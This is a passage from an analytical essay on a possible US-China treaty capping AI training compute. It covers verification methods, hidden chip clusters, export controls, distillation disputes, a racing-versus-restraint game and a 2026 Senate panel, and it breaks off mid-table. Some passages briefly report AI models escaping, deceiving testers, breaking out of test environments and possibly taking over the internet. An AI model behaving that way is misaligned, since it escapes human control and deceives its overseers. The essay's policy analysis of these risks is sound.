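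AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. At a Beijing security forum in September 2026, Xie Siqiang of China's Academy of Military Sciences called this a "speed deficit", according to the *Guangming Daily*'s website. He said that risks can spread in milliseconds, while negotiations on international rules often take years or more than a decade. Sullivan recalls that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, a single simple principle, took more than a year to negotiate. Unlike a limit on missile launchers, a compute cap might no longer be useful after five years. Triggers and expert panels let the rules change without a new negotiation, but governments have to accept future limits before they know what these will be.

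The most important difference is the source of the danger. American and Soviet leaders feared each other's missiles, and the treaties limited what one country could do to the other. A superintelligence out of control would harm its makers too, so a government convinced of that danger would have little reason to cheat. But a government that trusted its own laboratories to keep control would see a secret superintelligence as an enormous military advantage, and its rival would want inspections at least as thorough as those at Votkinsk. Leaders can also believe that their own scientists are careful while the other side's are reckless.

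A cap on AI therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. Finke's design assumes that they fear it about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more. According to a Russian summary by Minval Politika, the *Foreign Affairs* essay points out that AI has had no event like the bombings of 1945 to turn fear into political action, and that the escapes of AI models in 2026 were remote from most people's lives. Xi warned of a loss of control in July 2026, but two months later Trump dismissed such fears as a scam.

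## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

Even governments that feared AI enough to accept a cap would want proof that their rivals were keeping to it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on how well states can check it. An inspector could test a rival's newest model and still not know whether a more powerful one was running somewhere else.

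Most proposals have inspectors track AI chips. Baker and colleagues compare chips with the other things a developer needs: electricity, algorithms and data. Data centres use a lot of electricity, but so do many other users, so inspectors could learn little about AI from a country's power consumption. Algorithms and data take up so little space that inspectors could never be sure of finding them. The chips that train advanced AI have fewer other uses than electricity does, and a large training run takes thousands of them.

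The chips also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that the amount of compute is only an indirect sign of danger. They still prefer it to testing finished models, because testers cannot look for dangers nobody has thought of, and because a limit on compute lets regulators step in before the model exists.

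### Six layers of verification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme in which one side proves that it is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. This is harder for AI than it was for missiles, because a Soviet inspector could measure an American missile without acquiring it, but an inspector who copied a model's weights could use the model at once.

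Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND research institute, describe six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance with a rule on AI. All six are meant for large projects, which use thousands of chips for several months. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

**Security features in chips.** A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved system software. That software could record how the chip produced each result and sign the record, so inspectors could confirm that a company had trained a model with the code and data it declared. A related feature, confidential computing, would let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used one in a pilot with Anthropic.

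This layer gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but its security record is poor. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If the features worked, a rival would learn little more than whether a model had passed, but a rival that broke them might get the model itself.

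Inspectors could attach **network taps**, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and compare the sample with what the company says it is running. Taps can be added to existing data centres, but the best version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler arrangement of monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world.

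Taps pose a high risk to secrecy, because the traffic contains the company's data and parts of its models. The traffic also has to be unencrypted, or the company has to share the key. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries agree on one simple, public design for the taps, scan the devices for hidden parts, take some apart, and limit how much information can leave the site.

Sensors could record the electricity use, temperature and electromagnetic signals of a data centre's chips. Inspectors would use these readings to estimate how much computing the data centre had done and check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. They would also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training to see whether they got the same results. This would require sensors on every rack or even every chip, plus a separate computer cluster that both sides trusted.

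The readings alone reveal little, but the reruns need the company's model, code and data. The inspecting side would therefore supply and operate the cluster, while the host controlled everything that left the building. The method's main technical weakness is imprecision. If inspectors could measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5 percent, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips, enough to break a cap of 10²⁴ operations in under six days.

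**Whistleblowers.** Employees could report a violation of any kind, including a secret data centre. Inspectors would need regular private meetings with staff, a way to receive anonymous reports, and perhaps money to reward informants. Governments could set this up quickly, and a large project has many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a government could choose a small, loyal team, and AI is taking over more of the engineering work. An employee who told foreign inspectors about a secret state project would risk prison unless the law protected such reports. An employee might reveal more than the violation, so Baker and colleagues would limit reports to an agreed list of subjects.

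**Interviews.** Inspectors could question staff separately and look for contradictions. Limits on what they could ask about would protect the company's secrets. Interviews would need no special equipment and could start soon, but a well-prepared group might lie successfully. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors but advise against developing them, because governments could abuse them.

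National intelligence agencies can gather evidence through spies, intercepted messages and hacking, without the other country's permission. The United States and China already have these capabilities, and the IAEA has often learned of secret nuclear sites from national agencies. But an agency that breaks into a laboratory to check its compliance can also steal its models. A government may also be unable to show its evidence to others without exposing its source.

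The three layers that rely on people are therefore closest to ready, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The three technical layers could give firmer evidence, but they need much more research first.

### Declared sites and hidden sites

Under most of the proposals, governments or companies would first declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that these declarations were accurate and that the chips had no undeclared uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, meant to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

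Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could still answer users' questions but could not easily train a large model. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the option to shut chips down makes declared sites manageable. A shutdown would work technically, but it would be expensive for a company whose customers depended on those chips.

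Inspectors cannot switch off chips they have not found. They could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, but millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

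Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only about 15 percent of the chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for large data centres.

Undeclared sites were also the weak point of early nuclear inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes this to a design that focused on declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar imbalance in eight proposals for AI, which give more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones.

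### How long a hidden cluster would need

A simple calculation shows which hidden sites matter most. Assume that a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The time needed to reach the limit is:

time = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

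One chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years. The table divides this time among larger numbers of chips. The power figures are rounded, and the descriptions in the last column draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power needed | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 0.02 MW | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1 MW | A site the size of a shipping container |
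| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | A very large industrial site |

Sixteen chips are not an urgent problem, because they would take five years to reach the limit. Ten thousand chips would reach it in three days, before inspectors could notice the training run, agree on what it was and respond. Inspectors would therefore have to find a large cluster before anyone used it, preferably while it was under construction.

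The fastest clusters are also the easiest to see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with about 10,000 chips or more, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. They base this on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could also deliberately make a site harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could not be ruled out.

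A cluster of about 1,000 chips could be used to break the ban in a month, yet the building that houses it would look ordinary from outside. Electricity records would not be enough to identify it, because between about 1,300 and 30,000 known data centres use at least 1 megawatt, as do many factories.

A higher cap would be easier to enforce. Two other proposals set theirs at 10²⁷ operations, which 1,000 chips would take about 79 years to perform and 100,000 chips more than nine months. Inspectors could then concentrate on very large sites. But laboratories could legally build much more powerful models, so negotiators would have to choose between a strict cap and one they could check with confidence.

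### What the calculation leaves out

The table assumes that training with 10²⁴ operations will always produce an equally able model. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, then two years from now 1,000 chips could train a model of the same ability in less than four days instead of 29. Lowering the cap to compensate would force inspectors to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations indefinitely this way. They see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defences before a new capability spreads.

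The calculation also treats each cluster as a separate project. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain that newer training methods need less communication between chips, so developers can spread one run over several sites. If nothing were lost in coordination, ten sites with 1,000 chips each would reach the limit as fast as one site with 10,000. Satellites would be less useful for detecting such a project. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, and more sites would usually mean more people who might reveal the project.

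Developers can also improve a model after its main training, such as by training it further on difficult problems or giving it more time to work on each answer. MIRI's draft therefore separately limits later training to 10²³ operations. Even sixteen chips could reach that limit in about six months, and 1,000 chips in three days.

Finally, someone who copies a finished model does not need to train it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, after using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, by outside estimates. That is three times the cap in the example, yet anyone can download the model and start improving it. A thief could do the same with a stolen, unpublished model. Inspectors who count training operations would not detect either kind of copying, so a treaty would also need rules on protecting and publishing model weights.

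### Whether verification is good enough

Mauricio Baker, who also led the study of the six layers, was cautiously optimistic in 2023 that compliance could be checked. He reviewed inspections of nuclear materials, missiles and nuclear tests, and found that the strongest system in each group had no known major failure. Undetected violations, however, would not appear in the record. He concluded that, with enough preparation, AI inspectors would face no problem harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

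Baker attached two conditions. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the work done on them. Governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. He pointed out that every strong nuclear system had followed a weaker one. He accepted that governments might be less willing to pay for AI inspections, because they considered AI a less urgent danger.

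The first condition is still unmet. In 2025 Baker and colleagues suggested a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they had identified, but they still expected that a determined state could get round the technical layers. They listed grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one promising family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related research. Both sums are far less than the US government expected to spend each year on INF inspections. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make rules credible without exposing secrets.

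According to Fujimoto and Benz, a more basic obstacle is that no measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Even researchers who study the inner workings of models have not produced evidence of this that experts would generally accept. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous" models, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, as long as compute remains a reasonable guide to danger.

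Koopmanschap and Barten accept that inspectors can count chips, but doubt that inspectors can find them all. Both work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that supports an AI treaty, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Several imperfect layers of verification could still deter cheating. If each of the six independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. In practice the layers would tend to fail together, since a government that can silence its engineers can probably also prepare them for interviews.

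Whether an 88 percent chance of detection would be enough depends on the stakes. A few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of other warheads, but a government that expected superintelligence to determine the outcome of the rivalry might consider even a 12 percent chance of missing a secret project too high. On present evidence, inspectors could enforce a high cap that restricted only very large projects much more reliably than a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

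### What inspectors would learn about China

The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements supported verification in principle, but neither statement committed China to admitting foreign inspectors. Jiang Tianjiao and Xiao Qian propose hotlines and contact points, which would not require inspectors.

In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing would have the same suspicion of a treaty that relied on security features in American chips, and Washington would be unlikely to trust features designed by Huawei. The two governments would be more likely to accept separate taps and sensors that both countries could design and take apart.

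Inspectors would also count China's chips, including any that had arrived despite US export controls. Washington could use the count to judge how well those controls were working and how far behind China was in compute. American companies would risk exposing secrets too, but the country with less compute has more reason to hide how much it has.

A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets for sabotage. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. China, which relied on hiding its few missiles, never did the same. But satellites can already find many of the largest data centres, so China would reveal less by declaring them than it would have by declaring its missiles.

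## 2022 to 2026: how US-China competition obstructs agreement

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to hold China back. Under a treaty, inspectors would instead count AI chips to hold both countries to the same limit. The dispute over these controls has already blocked at least one official conversation about AI safety.

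### Chip controls and rented computing power

The controls at first covered shipments of chips but not access to them over the internet, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Some chips may also have reached China illegally. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

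A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to processing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than two years to do the computation used to train GPT-4 in 2022.

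The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that it formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chip exports but was never enforced by Washington. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get permission by 17 February 2027, and officials will decide case by case. The controls still have gaps because Washington allows Nvidia to sell some chips, such as the H200, to China under licence.

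The developer Moonshot is particularly exposed because it trains its models mainly on computing power rented abroad. A person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai and DeepSeek are less exposed because they have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

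Diplomacy is difficult because Washington asks China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while trying to keep China from building it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what such cooperation would look like. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that when American officials and technical experts went to Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls.

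One reply is to use the controls as a bargaining tool. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual slowdown. This threat works only if Beijing believes the pressure will ease once it signs. That is hard to believe when American politicians defend the controls as a way to stay ahead, because a country with that aim would keep them anyway.

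The controls could also make a future treaty harder to verify. Counting chips is feasible largely because so few factories make them, nearly all outside China. If American pressure leads China to build a complete chip industry, inspectors would have to track a second supply chain that foreigners cannot easily see.

### A lag of about seven months

The seven-month American lead that Finke assumes is an average from the research group Epoch AI, which compared the best models from the two countries since 2023. The gap ranged from about four months to fourteen over that period. Epoch published the figure early in 2026, before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Xiao Qian describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close that model came to the best American models.

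Comparisons of released models can also understate the lead, because companies withhold some of their strongest systems. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in cyberdefences.

The November rule may widen the gap again. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months, and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Yearly releases would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, so Moonshot would fall about three months further behind on average even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

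Both countries have reason to refuse a freeze at present levels. The United States would give up the chance to make its lead last. Some Americans in the industry think that the first country to build an AI that improves itself would gain an enormous strategic advantage, in which case a seven-month lead might be enough. China would have to accept second place for as long as the freeze lasted. Under a common cap on training compute, the United States would instead lose its lead.

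*Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, considers a more limited agreement. China and the United States could keep developing AI, but each would declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, so both would have warning of what the other was building. The article concedes that the leading country would refuse if it expected a durable, decisive advantage, since warning helps the country behind. The arrangement is most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

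America's AI lead over China has ranged from four to fourteen months within three years, so it does not look durable. This gives American leaders some reason to trade it for safety while they have it. But the argument fails if they expect AI to start improving itself before China catches up.

### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

In distillation, developers train one model on a more capable model's answers. A company might ask an American model a million difficult programming questions and train its own model on the solutions. The method cannot reproduce all of the stronger model's abilities, but it can transfer selected skills at much lower cost. Distillation is generally legal, and it is common in many countries.

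The dispute is about the scale of the distillation and whether it was permitted. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The same month, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design.

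Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The findings are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they do not show how much it contributed to any particular flagship model.

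The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. He also negotiated with Beijing over a dialogue on AI. This makes it harder for Chinese officials to treat safety talks as separate from American pressure on their companies.

The two governments have some room to settle their dispute over distillation. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but told the Americans they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official. They made no concrete commitments. The governments could leave the dispute to commercial negotiators, since an agreement on loss of control over AI would not depend on who had paid for which training data.

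If the American accusations are right, they also weaken one American objection to slowing down, which is that China would catch up. A pause by the leading developers would also slow their followers to the extent that they depend on distillation, because the models they learn from would stop improving. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly affect updates between major releases, while the large training runs behind flagship models depend more on computing power. China could therefore still close the gap during an American pause if it had enough chips.

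### Bans on each other's AI products

Each country has also become suspicious of the other's finished products. Xiao lists American restrictions on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and notes that US officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese AI models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

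A source at one leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers now fear a wider American ban on their open-weight models. Such a ban would reduce the foreign influence that Chinese companies have gained by giving their models away. It would do little against the terrorists and criminals who worry both governments, because copies already downloaded would still work.

Some of these suspicions may be well founded. A connected inverter can give attackers a way into a power grid, and a government has good reason to keep a rival's software out of its ministries. Such measures need not prevent cooperation on safety, since a country can ban officials from using a model and still let researchers test it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, included five American models in its early 2026 tests.

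Restrictions do harm when each one becomes a reason for the next. Xiao warns that such a cycle could undermine talks between the two governments, and asks both to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. The US government announced its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, two days before a summit began in Shenzhen. In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy proposes that the two sides start by sharing information on AI risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement.

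### Unequal treaties and the fear of second place

In the nineteenth century Britain and other foreign powers used war, or the threat of it, to make China sign what Chinese people call the "unequal treaties". China gave up territory, opened ports to foreign trade and lost control of its tariffs. According to *MAD problem*, this history has left Chinese officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner.

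Tong Zhao's own writing on nuclear weapons suggests how to deal with this scepticism. In *View From Beijing*, Zhao (2020) argued that effective engagement with China on nuclear arms control would probably require confidence-building measures. Such measures would let a weaker country begin without accepting limits or showing foreigners what it has.

Tong Zhao has also explained why China can be worse off staying out of arms control than joining it. He pointed out in *Arms Control Today* (2020) that the end of the INF Treaty had left China with a much larger security problem. China had never signed the treaty, but while it lasted the United States could not place medium-range missiles on land in Asia. He concluded that arms control can prevent future dangers, and that it would be worth China making a serious effort to join some measures if this helped to keep US-Russian arms control alive.

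The argument partly carries over to AI. Even a cap that Beijing considered unequal would restrain the United States, which has more chips, and without a cap China would face an American programme with no limits. But China benefited from the INF Treaty without being bound by it, whereas any AI cap that mattered would include China, so Beijing would have to give something up from the start.

Other Chinese objections concern the purpose of arms control. Chinese observers have seen it as a political contest in which the United States claims the moral high ground while continuing to seek superiority, according to an article in War on the Rocks from the Biden years. An American who recently met Communist Party advisers in Beijing reminded a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow had moved towards cooperation on nuclear risks after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied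 that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union", according to QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). An American who offers the Cold War as a model is asking China to take the position of the country that collapsed, even though arms control did not cause the Soviet collapse and spared Moscow some of the cost of the arms race.

According to an essay in China-US Focus, Western governments often expect rules and openness to create trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more commonly see trust as a condition for starting to cooperate. The essay acknowledges that AI may change this, because an out-of-control system could harm both countries before they had learned to trust each other. Cold War history supports the Western view that cooperation can come before trust. American and Soviet leaders did not trust each other in 1972, and SALT I worked because their satellites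 made trust less necessary.

### American suspicion that China would cheat

The corresponding fear in Washington is that China would sign a treaty and break it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing favours international arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts and officials would make American companies obey a treaty, while no independent authority would do the same in China.

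A journalist or a dissatisfied engineer is more likely to expose a secret project in California than one in a Chinese military laboratory. But this asymmetry was greater still between the United States and the Soviet Union, and American negotiators dealt with it by demanding inspections that did not depend on Soviet courts. China's record also does not fit very well with the theory that it wants to trap the United States in a treaty. A government with that aim would press for binding limits and weak checks, but China's proposals so far contain hardly any limits.

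Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suspects instead that Chinese officials talk about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". American diplomats also complain that China uses dialogue as leverage, and point out that it broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. These complaints are more relevant to whether China would keep talking in a crisis than to whether it would cheat on an agreement.

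*AI Dialogue with China*, from the think tank R Street Institute, supports regular talks and voluntary norms because neither requires the United States to hold back while China might not. But it recommends that American negotiators avoid binding commitments "at all costs". This protects the United States from the risk that China breaks a treaty, but it also rules out the only kind of agreement that would stop the two countries from racing each other to superintelligence.

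### What the two governments say about slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He therefore wanted Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on Chinese remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

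Beijing responded mainly to the second half. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo was more conciliatory the next day and called for safeguards against a loss of control. According to ETV Bharat, he also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, that the United Nations should have the main role, and that China gives equal weight to development and security.

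Guo did not say in either statement whether China would slow down. According to *MAD problem*, Chinese diplomats have suggested "pausing" AI development. But under China's current five-year plan, Lonergan notes, the country is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. That would be very hard to do during a pause.

Chinese officials now name many of the dangers that worry Amodei. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or break out of test environments. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains the remaining difference in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside laboratories while a model is in training, with checkpoints once it shows specified dangerous abilities. Chinese regulators can inspect training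 data and algorithms and require an assessment before a public launch, but neither Chinese nor American rules give outside evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory.

President Trump has been much blunter. On 13 September he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", using "SI" to mean AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)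 reports that Xi urged the two countries the same day to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

A two-country agreement need not count as "globalist regulation", and Trump's government has accepted a dialogue and an incident channel with Beijing. But a compute cap would plainly "control" AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, disagrees with Trump and wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. A treaty needs the president's signature, however, and no American negotiator can offer a cap while Trump holds this position.

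### An illustration: racing and restraint between two players

A simple game shows how much depends on what each government believes. Its numbers are only illustrative. Using two players is a reasonable simplification because, according to *MAD problem*, 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power is in the United States and China.

Each country either restrains its AI development or races. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Racing may also lead to a loss of control, which lowers each country's payoff by 10, whoever caused it. The probability of this is p if one country races and q if both do. The table gives one country's average payoff, first with no risk and then with p = 0.2 and q = 0.25.

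| This country | Its rival | No risk | With risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4 | 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.5 |

With no risk, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its promise.

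With the risk included, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back (3 against 2). Neither country then gains by cheating, so an agreement could be stable. But if the rival races, racing is still better (−1.5 against −2), because a country that holds back faces most of the danger anyway and also falls behind. Mutual racing is therefore stable too, even though it leaves both countries far worse off.

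Each country's choice now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to show restraint. If that probability is r, the average payoff is 3r − 2(1 − r) for restraint and 2r − 1.5(1 − r) for racing, so restraint is better when r is above one third. A government that thought its rival had only a 20 percent chance of keeping to the deal would race, even if it wanted the deal to succeed. Hotlines, inspections and public commitments can help raise r.

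Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Restraint is the better choice against a rival that restrains only if p is above 0.1. A government that thinks the risk is zero will race regardless, and a rival that knows this will race too, however frightened it is. When Trump calls fears about AI a scam, he gives Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington would hold back. If American officials think Chinese concern is only for show, they will doubt that Beijing would hold back. Finke expects governments that believe strongly in the danger to care less about protecting their sovereignty, which would make intrusive inspections easier to accept.

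The game wrongly treats the two countries as equals. Suppose China thinks a freeze would keep it in second place permanently, and so values mutual restraint at 1.5 instead of 3. Racing alone would still give it 2, so it would race even with p at 0.2 and even if it were certain that the United States would hold back. Inspections would not solve that problem. The United States would have to offer better terms, such as access to chips or a cap that let China catch up, and its present policy is designed to deny China both.

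## April 2026: the Senate panel and the call for a treaty

In the spring of 2026, most politicians of both parties in Washington spoke of AI as a race against China. Bernie Sanders broke with them by asking American and Chinese scientists how their countries could work together, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). The panel he chaired on the evening of 29 April was a public discussion with no power to make policy, and it lasted about 75 minutes. Most people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China, where it was seven in the morning on 30 April. The other two speakers were David Krueger and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the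 Future of Life Institute.

### Four experts, four sets of answers

Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton exaggerates when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. According to the transcript Pekingnology published, Tegmark answered that Hinton is "sugarcoating it" and that the risk from unregulated development is probably a lot higher than 20 percent. Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acts. He added that most experts who publish in the leading venues see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey published five months later was 10 percent, which supports his claim.

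Zeng agreed that the danger is serious but gave no number. Sanders never asked Xue the question, so Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) goes too far in reporting that all four panellists thought such warnings were not overstated.

Sanders then asked how well scientists understand the systems they build. Krueger said he had recently asked a workshop of specialists who thought they could reliably tell whether an AI was going to turn against people, and nobody raised a hand. Tegmark said that developers don't know how a model's abilities work because they grow it from data and computing power instead of programming those abilities into it. He had led a research group that studied the inner workings of models, but left the field because dangerous abilities were arriving much faster than researchers were learning how models work.

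The speakers disagreed most about what would follow if somebody built a superintelligence. Krueger thinks building one might take about five years, and that human extinction is the most likely outcome with anything like present technology. Tegmark wanted people to build only controllable tools instead, for example to find cures for cancer. Zeng said he saw "a very different picture" from Krueger's, in which a superintelligence might be deeply altruistic.

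They also asked for different things:

| Speaker | What he asked for | Use of the nuclear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Dialogue and cooperation between countries; regretted that there was no treaty | Cold War treaties; Reagan and Gorbachev |
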